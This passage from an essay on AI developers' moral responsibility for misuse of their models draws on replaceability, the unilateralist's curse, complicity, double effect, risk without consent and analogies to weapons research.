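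This is a good reply when one reckless developer could cause the whole disaster alone, as with the superintelligence that Carlsmith had in mind. Restraint by the others may then only delay it. Most misuse is different because the harm accumulates. If three out of four companies held back, there might be less misuse, provided that criminals couldn't all get what they wanted from the fourth. Open weights are closer to Carlsmith's case, since a single release can supply everyone.

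His reply also leaves open what the companies that do think alike should do. Venkatesh describes the philosopher Donald Regan's theory of co-operative utilitarianism, on which each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to get the best results possible given how everybody else behaves. On this view, careful companies should treat the reckless ones as part of their circumstances and work out the best joint response, which may not be to stop. Suppose that three careful companies add 16 units of harm each, and that reckless rivals would cause 200 by themselves. If the three leave together, they remove 48 units. But if their example was making the rivals 30% safer, leaving also adds 60, and the world is worse off by 12. Correlated reasoning can therefore favour building as well as refusing, depending again on how much the careful companies influence their rivals.

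It is also hard to tell which companies would go ahead regardless. A company may say it will never stop because it hopes its rivals will give up, or because it expects none of them to stop, in which case it is reasoning just as they are. According to Gan, six leading AI and chip companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. The accord shows that the companies can agree on safety measures, but not whether any of them would slow down if the others did.

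Carlsmith's reply is often stronger for an individual researcher, because a laboratory needs only one willing applicant. But if most of the people who could do the job well share the researcher's doubts, the laboratory may have to hire someone noticeably worse.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Disagreement among developers creates a different problem. Suppose that ten companies each have a model whose open release would do slightly more harm than good. Nine judge this correctly, but the tenth underestimates the danger and publishes the weights. The result is much the same as if all ten had been wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, called this the unilateralist's curse, and it can happen even if everyone wants only the common good.

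Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it. They thought the benefits of undermining nuclear secrecy outweighed the danger of helping other countries build the bomb.

The mathematics is simple. If *p* is the chance that one developer wrongly judges a harmful release to be worthwhile, and *N* developers judge independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

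1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

In one case that Bostrom and colleagues calculated, releasing a model does one unit of net harm and the developers' estimates have a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer then has about a 16% chance of mistakenly releasing it. The chance that at least one developer releases the model rises to about 50% with four developers and about 82% with ten, even though each developer is no more likely to make the mistake.

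A consequentialist can respond by distrusting her own optimism. Before releasing something that others have held back, she should assume that her estimate of its value is the most favourable of all, and ask whether the release would still look worthwhile. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a simpler rule: she should go ahead only if she thinks most of those able to release it would favour doing so. They call the general idea the principle of conformity.

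This argument is a better reason to hold back a release that nobody else has made than to stay out of a crowded industry, where a newcomer may take other companies' decisions to build similar models as evidence in favour. That evidence is poor, because the companies able to build frontier models are largely those that thought building them would be good, or at least profitable. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a project wrong may never have acquired the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those who have the ability will favour it.

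The model also assumes that the project is equally valuable whoever carries it out, which a careful developer would deny. The assumption is nearly right for open weights, because the developer can't control how people use the AI after release. It fits less well when a company keeps the AI on its own computers and can refuse customers.

The curse can also work against restraint. Bostrom and colleagues note that the same problem arises when any one member of a group can block a joint effort, such as a treaty that every signatory has to ratify. A pause in AI development could have this problem if it depends on every leading company, because the company least in favor could end it even if all the others are right to want it.

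The principle of conformity can also discourage acts that turn out to be valuable. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals whose contemporaries disapproved. They reply that other pressures may once have held such people back too much, and that these pressures are probably weaker in modern science, which honours whoever is first. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that the pressures to conform are still strong and that a general rule against acting alone would slow progress, but it accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution. Ellsberg's leak is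 also a poor guide to releasing a powerful AI model, because he gave the public information about its own government, whereas releasing a model can give a stranger the means to attack someone else.

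## The deontological case for refusing

A large enough benefit can outweigh any consequentialist reason to refuse. If a careful company would reduce its rivals' harm by more than it adds, a consequentialist has to approve of it building a model, even though that model will help some criminals hurt people. Deontologists think the victims may still have a complaint against the company. But it is hard to explain how a company can wrong someone through a crime that it didn't commit and tried to prevent.

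### Complicity

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people can be responsible for what a group does even if their own part made no difference. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. In *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an imaginary airman admits that his group killed 35,000 civilians for no military purpose, but doesn't care because he had no effect on the number of deaths. Most of us would think something was morally wrong with him.

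Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes the principle Kutz draws from such cases, that I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally participate in their wrong, "independently of the actual difference I make". If this is right, the weapons scientist can't excuse himself by saying that someone else would have taken the job, because that would show only that he made no difference.

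For Kutz, participating means acting with a shared goal. If you buy the cheese for a picnic and I buy the wine, each purchase makes sense only as part of the picnic, and each of us can say that we had a picnic. But a company that opposes misuse shares no such goal with the criminal who uses its model to break into a hospital's network. So although Kutz's principle connects an engineer to her company's project of building and selling the model, however small her part, it doesn't obviously connect the company to the criminal.

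Kutz has two cases that seem closer to AI. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe it uses them in land mines as well as consumer products. Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university laboratory on technology that will probably go into weapons. The US Defense Department funds her work, but she says she only works in the lab. Kutz thinks both are complicit, because their work makes sense only as part of the larger project. In both cases, however, the organisation employing or funding them wants the weapons. We can learn something from these cases about an AI researcher whose employer sells to an army, but little about one whose employer is trying to keep criminals out.

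Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology. Kutz thinks that Miriam can't sincerely keep believing she is just a lab worker, but some people deceive themselves well enough to do so. Pauer-Studer would ask instead whether a person's description of their job is coherent, given the standards of the organisation they serve. A safety researcher who says "I only make the model safer" might fail this test at a company that releases models on schedule whatever the safety team finds. But this test also holds people responsible for what their own organisation does.

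Other philosophers think that a shared goal isn't needed. In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) argues that in most cases, what an accomplice culpably helped to cause is enough to explain her responsibility. Someone who supplies a gun for an armed robbery is responsible because her action risked causing one. Lawyers disagree about whether an accomplice must want the crime to succeed or need only know that she is making it possible. An AI company that expects misuse but opposes it would be an accomplice only on the second view, and perhaps not even then, since it rarely knows about any particular crime in advance.

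In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) also define complicity as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing. According to a review of the book, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a young soldier in a war-torn country once asked Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes. She didn't share his purpose, but she later wondered whether her answer had made her complicit in any rape he went on to commit.

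*Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* counts a person as complicit if they contribute voluntarily and know, or ought to know, both that they are contributing and that there is something wrong with what they are contributing to. It emphasises that the contributor's purpose doesn't affect whether they are complicit. A company that releases a model after its own tests show that it would help attackers could therefore be complicit in their attacks, even if its terms of use forbid them.

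How much blame it deserves is a further question, for which Lepora and Goodin have a formula. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives it as

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × P).

R is the contributor's responsibility, which depends on how freely and knowingly they acted. B is how bad the main wrong is, C is the size of the contribution, and P is how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint bears no blame because R is zero. For a company that opposes misuse, P is zero, but the first part of the formula still applies.

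Suppose, with invented scores from 0 to 1, that an AI company has R = 0.6, B = 0.9 and C = 0.2. Its blame is about 0.11. A programmer who writes an attack tool to order for a criminal gang might have R = 1, B = 0.9, C = 0.7 and P = 0.5, which gives 1.13, about ten times as much. Nobody could measure these factors so precisely, but the difference seems about right for a single crime. The company, however, may contribute to thousands of crimes.

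The size of the contribution depends partly on how close it is to the harm, whether the contributor can reverse it, and how essential it was. Publishing a model's weights is hard to reverse. A contribution is less essential if someone else is willing to make it, so Lepora and Goodin can count a developer's replaceability somewhat in its favor, while Kutz would not.

The obvious objection is that this makes almost everybody complicit, including the company that supplies the criminal's electricity. Lepora and Goodin set the threshold low because they want people to recognise early that they have a case to answer. They also think complicity is sometimes the best option in a bad situation. Their account therefore requires a developer to justify its involvement with more than good intentions, but doesn't give it a duty to abstain.

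### Doing, enabling and allowing

Suppose a company defends its model by pointing to the diseases it may help cure. If the company refuses to build the model, it allows some people to die of those diseases. If it builds the model, other people die through misuse. Most deontologists think doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, so if building counts as doing harm, the cures may not justify it. If building only counts as allowing harm, the company is choosing which deaths to allow, and it can reasonably choose the option with fewer deaths.

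The philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished between starting or sustaining a harmful sequence of events, removing a barrier that would have stopped it (which she called "enabling"), and failing to stop it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, she thought enabling was a way of allowing harm. But *The Moral Status of Enabling Harm* (2011) lists several philosophers who think many cases of enabling are morally no different from doing harm.

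Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling harm as a third category, distinct from doing harm and allowing it. *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard 2019) explains their view with three cases in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures Bill. In the first, Sue pushes the cart. In the second, the cart is already rolling and she doesn't put a rock in its way. In the third, there is a rock in its way and she removes it. Nearly everybody agrees that Sue harms Bill in the first case and merely allows the harm in the second. People disagree about the third, and are more likely to say that she harmed him if she knew how badly he would be hurt and could easily have left the rock alone. Barry and Øverland conclude that we should be willing to give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it.

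Lack of skill is a bit like the rock. It stops many people who might like to break into a bank's computers, and a model that supplies the skill removes that barrier. But the cart was already rolling when Sue arrived, whereas some misusers would never have started if the model hadn't made the crime look easy. A model that works as an agent may also carry out much of the attack itself, and if it runs on the company's own computers, the company is doing more than removing a barrier.

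Warren Quinn's account of the distinction between doing and allowing harm helps here. Suppose you are on a train that will run over someone tied to the track. You could stop it, but you let it continue because you want to reach your destination. Quinn thinks that you kill the person, because you intend the train to keep going. If you had some other reason for not stopping it, and wouldn't have minded someone else doing so, you would merely have allowed the death. An AI company that would be glad if the police caught its criminal customers seems more like the passenger who merely allows the death. But if it knows that attacks are under way and keeps the service running because a shutdown would reduce its sales, it begins to look like the passenger who kills.

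Woollard thinks it also matters who owns the barrier. If Victor's car would stop a boulder that is rolling towards him, someone who drives the car away does harm to Victor. Someone who drives away their own car only enables harm, which Woollard counts as a kind of allowing. Nobody owns the public's ignorance of how to make a virus, so on this view a developer who reduces it may only be enabling harm.

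Glover doubted that any of this matters as much as deontologists think. Many people feel that if something terrible is going to happen, they should at least not be the one who does it. He pointed out that this assumes a deliberate act is worse than a deliberate omission with the same foreseeable result. He thought we would be more sceptical of that assumption if we looked closely at the usual arguments for it.

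James Rachels gave an example in the same year. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Most people think Jones is just as bad as Smith. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn replies that an unjustified killing and an unjustified failure to save can be equally bad even though killing is much harder to justify. Jones had no justification, so his case doesn't show how we would judge him if he had a good one, such as having to save five other children. I find no fault in that distinction, but it has a drawback.

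The deontological case depends heavily on whether building AI counts as doing harm or allowing it, and there is no firm answer. Glover's doubt about that distinction is also a problem for developers, because if acts and omissions are morally equal, a company can't defend itself by saying that it only enabled the harm.

### Harm that is foreseen but not intended

The doctrine of double effect is a traditional test for when someone may do something they know will have a bad result. *The principle of double effect in ethics* lists five conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself. The person must intend only the good effect, and the bad effect must not be the means to it. There must be a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect, and there must not be a less troubling way to achieve the good one.

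Building a general-purpose model usually meets the conditions about intention and means, because if no one misused the model, the company would still get everything it wanted and the model would still lead to the same cures. This isn't true of a dealer who sells rifles to a warlord for a massacre, since the warlord is buying them only to carry it out.

It isn't certain that the doctrine applies to such cases. Uniacke, in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Ethics of Dual Use*, asks whether it is relevant to dual-use dilemmas at all, though several writers assume that it is. In the usual examples, one person's act produces both the good and the bad effect, whereas with misuse somebody else freely chooses to produce the bad one. If this difference matters, it probably makes the developer's position easier to defend, so it is useful to test that defence without relying on it.

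The argument depends mostly on proportionality. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's model would save 1,000 lives through better medicine and lead to 50 deaths through misuse. The company may prefer to count only what its own decision changes. If there was a 90% chance that a rival would have built an equally good and equally dangerous model, the company's decision adds an expected 100 lives saved and 5 deaths. The ratio is 20 to 1 either way, but the company can't take credit for all 1,000 lives saved and answer for only 5 of the deaths.

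The doctrine doesn't set a minimum ratio. Aid agencies face a similar problem. Rowe's *Providing Aid and Foreseeing Harm* mentions a United Nations programme that would have let the Syrian regime decide how to distribute relief funds, and a drought in East Africa in which a militant group controlled some of the hardest areas to reach. An agency can argue that hungry people need food now and may have no other way of getting it. The benefits an AI company provides may be far larger, but they are less certain, and another company could often provide them.

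The company also has to show that it could not have obtained the benefits in a less troubling way. If researchers could find most of the cures with a specialised medical model, or with a general one that only vetted laboratories could use, then the cures don't justify giving everyone the weights. So double effect tends to support safeguards and limited access, and supports refusing altogether only when the harm would be out of proportion to the benefits even with those measures.

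The doctrine is also easy to abuse. First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect* reports that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought the doctrine crucial, blamed "double-think" for her fellow Catholics' lack of concern about killing innocent people in war. A company can similarly abuse it by focusing on the cures it intends and barely considering the deaths it foresees but doesn't intend.

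### Risk without consent

Most of the 50 people who die in the example are not among the 1,000 whose lives are saved. Nobody asked the 50 whether they would accept the risk, and some of them may never have used AI. A deontologist can object to this even if more people are saved than die.

Quinn's reason for taking the objection seriously is that if other people may injure or kill me whenever they stand to gain more than I lose, my body belongs to the community to use as it thinks best, rather than to me. It is mine only if my say over what happens to it sometimes overrides other people's greater needs.

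But Quinn was writing about harming people, which is different from putting them at risk. Suppose a model gives each of the world's eight billion people a one in ten million chance of dying through misuse. No individual has much to complain about, since most of us accept larger risks for trivial reasons. But the company should expect about 800 deaths, and each of those people will have lost everything. One of the harder questions in the ethics of risk is whether we should judge the decision by the tiny risk to each person beforehand or by the 800 deaths afterwards.

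Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, discusses acts that are wrong only because they risk enabling someone else to do wrong. In one example, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal drives it and wrecks people's property. If the vandal escapes, the owners can demand compensation from the worker, who should have known he was making the damage more likely even though he didn't want it. This supports a duty to take precautions and to pay when they fail. Whether it also supports a duty not to build frontier AI depends on whether the precautions can be good enough.

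The main objection is that ordinary activities put people at risk without their consent. Drivers endanger pedestrians. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics help create resistant bacteria that may kill somebody else's patient. If everyone at risk had a veto, hardly anybody could do anything.

One reply is that nearly everyone benefits from the arrangements that involve these risks. Even a person who never drives needs ambulances and deliveries, and may need antibiotics. AI developers can say the same about their models, and they may be right in the long run. But someone who dies in an attack before the benefits arrive won't share in them.

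A better reply is that drivers don't set their own rules. Public authorities decide who may drive and how fast, and many countries require drivers to carry insurance to compensate the people they injure. On this view, the wrong lies more in deciding privately how much risk strangers must bear than in creating the risk. A company could largely answer the complaint by submitting to public rules and insuring against misuse. But insurance can't do much for the victims of an engineered pandemic, and a government can consent only on behalf of its own citizens.

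### What if everyone did it?

Many people first respond to the replaceability argument by asking what would happen if everyone acted on it. David Lyons objected, and Glover agreed, that the answer depends on how we describe the act. "What if everyone broke their promises?" has a different answer from "What if everyone broke a promise when it was the only way to save a life?" Lyons argued that utilitarians have to describe every feature of the act that affects how good or bad its results are. For the weapons scientist, that includes the fact that someone else is willing to take his place, so asking what would happen if everyone did the same leads to the same answer as asking about his choice alone.

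Gertrude Ezorsky and J. H. Sobel tried to save the test by restricting which facts about other people's behaviour the description could include. Sobel used cases like the prisoner's dilemma to show that the restricted test does give different answers. Glover objected that some of those answers are disastrous, as when a country disarms alone.

A follower of Immanuel Kant can argue differently, because Kant's test is whether I could will that everyone acted on my maxim (the principle I am acting on), not whether the total results are good. The Kantian can't simply leave the substitute out of the maxim, since the scientist's whole reason for thinking he may take the job is that someone else would take it if he refused. But the Kantian can ask what sort of reason this is.

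Suppose ten scientists are equally qualified for a weapons job. Each believes that nobody should make the weapon and would take the job only because the other nine would. The laboratory then gets its weapon, even though all ten think it shouldn't be made. A scientist who thinks nobody should do this work can hardly will a principle that guarantees it gets done. The argument is about what he can consistently will, so it doesn't depend on predicting what the others would do.

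The Kantian reply works much less well when the substitute has reasons of their own. A reckless company that wants to make money will build whether or not careful companies set a bad example. The careful company's maxim might be to build with good safeguards when a less careful company would otherwise get the customers. It could will that everyone did that, since every company would then be careful. So the reply works best against developers who, like the weapons scientist, admit that nobody should do the work and whose only defence is that somebody will.

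Another complaint is about fairness. Lyons and Colin Strang thought it wrong to benefit from a joint effort while leaving the work to others. In Lyons's example, a car needs six men to push it uphill and eight offer to help. Glover agreed that someone who doesn't push may be acting unfairly, because the others have to push harder. He didn't think this applied to voting, since my staying at home doesn't make it harder for anyone else to vote.

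Restraint in AI is more like pushing the car. If four companies hold back a dangerous feature and a fifth releases it, the four lose customers and find it harder to keep holding back. They can fairly complain that the fifth is taking advantage of their restraint. Companies that were all racing anyway couldn't make this complaint, because there would be no restraint to take advantage of.

### Weapons that outlive their reasons

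In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, the philosopher John Forge argues against weapons research even when the researcher has a good cause. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 rifle in 1946 to defend the Soviet Union. Sixty years later, he told The Times that he didn't worry when people used his guns for national liberation or defence, but that it upset him when they used the guns to kill peaceful people. He calmed himself by remembering why he had invented the rifle.

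Forge doesn't think this should have calmed him. A weapons researcher mainly produces a design, and a design doesn't wear out as a rifle does. Anyone with the materials and skill can use it again, for any purpose. Enthusiasts still build the onager, for example, a catapult that Archimedes' side used at the siege of Syracuse in 212 BC. A researcher may have an excellent reason for designing a weapon, such as defending against an invasion, but the design will still exist after that reason is gone.

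The physicist Leo Szilard learned this much sooner than Kalashnikov. He feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb, and from 1935 to 1942 he pushed for research into whether one was possible. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that followed, produced three bombs in 1945. By then it was clear that Germany had never had a bomb programme, and Szilard no longer thought the project was justified. In June he and other scientists proposed demonstrating the bomb on an uninhabited island. The government ignored them and dropped two bombs on Japanese cities.

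Forge considers several ways to justify weapons research. A researcher might work only on defensive weapons, but Forge thinks there is no such thing, because an aggressor also needs to defend himself against the country he attacks. Precise weapons can destroy a bridge and spare the hospital next to it, but they also help someone who wants to hit the hospital. A country can build a weapon for deterrence and later use it in an ordinary war, as the United States did when it replaced the nuclear warheads on some of its cruise missiles with conventional ones and used the missiles in the Gulf Wars.

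The researcher may also say that she harms nobody, since she only does experiments and calculations. Forge answers with what he calls the means principle: nobody may knowingly supply others with a means of doing harm unless the harm itself is justified. He says the word "knowingly" can cause problems, but not for someone in a weapons laboratory, because weapons are for killing people and destroying things.

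The means principle is difficult to apply to AI. The developer of a general-purpose model knows that somebody will probably misuse it, but so does a manufacturer of kitchen knives. *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) gives the example of a pattern-recognition algorithm that could select military targets or, with some changes, identify cancer cells. If the means principle forbids everything that someone might use to do harm, it also forbids the cancer research.

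In "Responsible Dual Use", a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, Forge calls something dual-use only if the risk or threat of its use in a weapon is high enough, which largely excludes things like kitchen knives. He also thinks that scientists have a special responsibility to consider where their work may lead, because science affects people so deeply. If a railway guard forgets to check the doors and an accident follows, the guard is to blame in a way that a passenger isn't. On this view, an AI researcher who never thought about misuse is more like the guard. Forge describes his approach to dual-use research as "cautious and restrictive", though it falls some way short of the ban he favours for weapons.

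His point about designs applies better to AI. Published weights are like Kalashnikov's design, since anyone can copy them and they will outlast the developer's reasons for publishing them. A company that keeps its model on its own computers has more control. Forge's only consolation for Kalashnikov was the suggestion that weapons researchers work only under an immediate threat, keep the patents, license their designs until the threat has passed, and then have the weapons destroyed. He admitted that this might sound utopian, but an AI company can do part of it quite easily by switching a model off.

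But the company can't switch off what its staff and competitors have learned from building the model. It may also get new owners, or come under pressure from a government with other plans. Szilard's experience is a particular warning to companies that build AI to stay ahead of authoritarian states. If those states turned out to be less dangerous than the companies feared, the companies would still have their models, investors and customers, and it would be surprising if everybody agreed to stop.

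### Too many prohibitions

Glover expected some readers to reject all weighing of consequences and say that certain acts, such as working on chemical weapons, are simply forbidden. He thought they could justify this prohibition only by appealing to authority or intuition. They would also need a great many prohibitions to cover everything people excuse by saying it makes no difference. The list might start with chemical weapons research and arms sales to murderous regimes, and go on to include forgetting to vote in an election whose result one cares about. Glover preferred simpler moral systems. More seriously, he saw no principle for deciding what belonged on the list, and he feared that enough absolute prohibitions might forbid every way out of a bad situation.

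A deontologist could instead hold a few very general prohibitions, such as one on killing innocent people, with rules for resolving conflicts between them. Glover replied that nobody had worked out such a system in enough detail to show what disasters it might require us to accept. A general prohibition on killing also doesn't settle the AI case, because the developer doesn't kill anyone and the dispute is about how far the prohibition extends to people who unintentionally help those who do.

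Most arguments for refusing don't need absolute prohibitions. Lepora and Goodin allow complicity when it is the lesser evil, and Forge, in *The Morality of weapons research*, says that even his account of the engineer's duty not to provide the means to harm is "not, however, absolutist". This avoids the worst of Glover's complaint. But a duty that gives way when the stakes are high enough needs some account of where that threshold lies, and a company that expects to cure most diseases will always think its work meets it.

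An absolute rule would be harder to argue with. A developer might refuse to publish the weights of any model that gives substantial help with making biological weapons, whatever the benefits. The rule is clear, and many people who disagree about other parts of this debate could accept it. Glover would challenge its defenders to explain why this rule should be absolute when a rule against publishing the underlying biology is not. The natural answer is that the model would help far more people do far more damage, but that is an argument from consequences.

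## The case that only the misuser is to blame

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network. He knows what he is doing, nobody is forcing him, and the company that built the model has told him not to. The company can argue that the crime was his decision. If that is a good defense, the company doesn't have to show that a rival would have built the model anyway, or that the model does more good than harm.

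### The intervening agent

The best-known account of why another person's choice matters is *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken near a forest. If a light breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, he caused the fire. But suppose the flames are about to go out when a second man, acting independently, deliberately pours petrol on them. Hart and Honoré thought the second man caused the forest fire and the first did not, because the second man made a choice, whereas the breeze is just part of the circumstances.

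A choice has this effect only if it is free, informed and deliberate. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint doesn't choose freely, so we still say the robber caused the loss. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an English case that shows why the choice has to be informed. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know it was poisoned, and she ate part of it and handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of the murder.

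The criminal who attacks the hospital meets all these conditions. If we passed his blame back to the company, we would be treating his decision as a natural event rather than a choice. The blame would also spread to the chip maker and the universities that trained the engineers, since they contributed too. Life would be very difficult if we all had to answer for whatever strangers did with the things we taught or sold them. It seems fairer to hold responsible the person who chose the harm and could most easily have prevented it.

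Lawyers call such a choice a *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for a new intervening act. Krook considers how an AI developer might use this as a defence when a user jailbreaks its model. The developer would have to identify the user and prove that he got around the safeguards, and might also have to prove that the safeguards were good enough. Krook thinks it would be unconscionable to let a company with weak safeguards rely on the defence, and would allow it only for sophisticated jailbreaks.

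These conditions narrow the defence considerably. If the model simply answers a criminal's question, the criminal hasn't defeated any safeguard. A company that publishes its model's weights often can't identify the misuser, since people can run the model without an account. And the user's free choice is no longer enough by itself to break the chain of causation, because that also depends partly on what the developer did beforehand.

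More generally, a later act may not break the chain of causation if the first person should have foreseen it and guarded against it. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole some jewellery. The thief acted freely and deliberately, but the Court of Appeal held the decorator liable, because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

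Foreseeing the theft can't be enough to make the decorator liable, because a neighbour who noticed the open door might have foreseen it just as well and would have owed nothing. The decorator was also responsible for the house while he was alone in it. An AI company could say that it never took responsibility for the hospital, but it let strangers use something dangerous that it controlled, which is a common reason for having to take care. How much misuse AI developers can foresee is a separate question.

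Even if the criminal alone caused the harm, others may also be to blame. The first man in Hart and Honoré's example didn't burn down the forest, but throwing a lighted cigarette into bracken was still careless. One person's blame also doesn't reduce another's. If two people plan a murder together, neither is less to blame because the other was involved. So the criminal can be completely to blame while the company is also to blame for something.

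### Neutral tools

A developer might answer that it has done nothing blameworthy, because technology is neutral. According to Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022), open-source contributors say they just provide a neutral tool and that ethics is up to the users, whom they often don't know. The free software movement encourages this attitude by insisting that people should be free to run a program for any purpose.

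*When AI Moves Downstream*, by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, discusses interviews with developers of open-source software for making deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos of people. Some developers said they could not control what users did because the project was open source. The interviewers pointed out that the developers had chosen to make it open source.

The neutrality claim is true in the sense that only people can be morally guilty, which Koepsell (2009) accepts in *On Genies and Bottles* when discussing crossbows and nuclear weapons. But the dispute is about the people who made the technology and handed it over. Koepsell observes that even the most enthusiastic American gun owner can't legally own a tactical nuclear bomb, although the bomb would hurt nobody until someone decided to use it.

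A neutral tool can also make bad behaviour easier. Floridi (2013), in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, uses the term "moral enablers" for things that are morally neutral but can greatly help or hinder good and bad conduct. A model that refuses to write malicious software and one that writes it on request may both be tools, but the developer's choice between them affects how many criminals get the software.

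Krook thinks AI agents are no longer mere tools. A burglar has to use a crowbar himself, but he could tell an agent what he wants and leave it to act on its own. He is still guilty of whatever he asked for, because he gave the instruction freely and deliberately, but the developer's product carries out much of the crime.

### Leaving it to the public

Edward Teller, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb and later championed the hydrogen bomb, gave a democratic reason for limiting scientists' responsibility. In a 1950 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he argued that scientists should find out how nature works and explain what people can do with that knowledge. He thought the American people and their representatives should decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb and how to use it.

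This argument has considerable merit. Nobody elected the physicists, and knowing how to split an atom doesn't make someone a good judge of foreign policy. People could reasonably object if a few AI researchers decided which technologies everyone else could have.

Teller had not always been so sure that scientists should stay out of such decisions. Late in the Second World War, Szilard circulated a petition about how to use the first atomic bombs, arguing that the people who developed the weapon had a special responsibility to give their views. According to Thomsen's *Physics and Military Research*, Teller agreed at first, but Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded him that scientists had no special expertise in geopolitics and should defer to people with more experience. Yet Oppenheimer himself played a part in the decision. The physicist James Franck took the opposite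 view from Teller's. *The past and future of RRI* records him saying that scientists could "no longer disclaim direct responsibility" for how people used their discoveries.

Teller's argument shows at most that scientists shouldn't overrule the public. Someone can accept a parliament's right to declare war and still refuse to fight. The public also needs to know what it is deciding about, but in 1945 the bomb was a secret. AI companies similarly know things about their unreleased models that voters don't. *The Idea of Precaution*, which concerns biotechnology, points out that researchers are often the first or only people able to recognise a danger, and concludes that they must alert the authorities and the public early.

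The argument also applies poorly to misuse. When an elected government drops a bomb, the scientists who built it can at least say that the public's representatives made the decision, but AI developers can't say this when a criminal uses their model to attack a hospital.

Koepsell calls the idea behind such arguments the "scientific firewall". It holds that scientists may investigate whatever they like, while engineers and politicians answer for how people use the results. He rejects it, partly because of what happened with smallpox. By 1977 an international campaign had eliminated the disease in nature, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept frozen stocks of the virus. When governments considered destroying them, some scientists argued for keeping them for research, and the stocks survived. Koepsell cites evidence that the Soviet Union turned the virus into a weapon and that some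 of it probably left the official stores. Researchers now justify work on smallpox partly by the danger that terrorists will get hold of it, which they wouldn't have to worry about if the two countries had destroyed their stocks. The scientists who argued for keeping the virus did more than discover a fact that somebody else abused, because they helped to preserve the means of misuse.

Koepsell wants scientists to make a rough calculation before they pursue dangerous research. Let R be the risk, L the likelihood that others will discover and use the same thing independently, and P the potential benefit of investigating now. The research is justified only if

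L + P > R.

For smallpox research after eradication, Koepsell suggests R = 90, L = 70 and P = 10. L + P is 80, which is less than R, so the research isn't justified. The sum is strange because it adds a probability to a benefit. It can also justify research that helps nobody. If L were 95 and P were 0, the smallpox research would pass merely because other people were likely to do it. But Koepsell can give up the formula and keep his main point, that scientists have to think about how people will use their work.

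### A division of moral labour

*The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) looks for the best defence of people who don't think about how their research might be misused. Douglas defines "scientific isolationism" as the view that we may decide which science to pursue or publish without morally assessing its likely uses. Oppenheimer came close to this view when he said that if you see something "technically sweet", you do it first and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

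The attitude is still common. *Uncertainties and uncertain risks of emerging biotechnology applications* quotes a workshop participant who found it "very sobering" to talk to university biotechnologists who thought it wasn't their job to consider such matters.

Douglas starts with a presumption against isolationism. We expect arms manufacturers to consider what their customers will do with the weapons. We expect the same of companies whose cleaning products can be turned into illegal drugs, even though they don't intend this use. People can also use scientific knowledge well or badly, so scientists need a good reason to exempt themselves, and Douglas examines four proposed reasons.

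Some scientists say that knowledge is valuable in itself. Douglas replies that this would justify ignoring how knowledge is used only if its value almost always outweighed everything else. If it did, governments should fund hospitals only to the extent that they help science.

Others say that nobody can predict how people will use a discovery. But misuse is more likely when there is a clear way to make a weapon from the discovery and known groups want one. Governments deciding whether to arm rebels in a civil war also face great uncertainty, and few people think this entitles them to ignore what the rebels might do.

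A third defence is that one scientist's restraint makes no difference, because someone else will soon publish the same result. Douglas doubts that this is always true. In January 2012, researchers agreed to a 60-day pause in experiments that made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. Any of them could have broken the pause, but it lasted a year.

Douglas thinks the most promising defence is the division of moral labour. Lawyers fight for their clients and leave the legal system to produce a just verdict. Doctors do their best for each patient while other people decide how to share out the health budget. Similarly, AI developers might concentrate on building good models while regulators set limits and courts punish misusers. This could be efficient, because nobody would do the same assessment twice, the work would go to people with the right expertise, and one agency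 could assess many similar projects together. A developer who makes this argument can agree that misuse matters a great deal, and claim only that other people are responsible for dealing with it.

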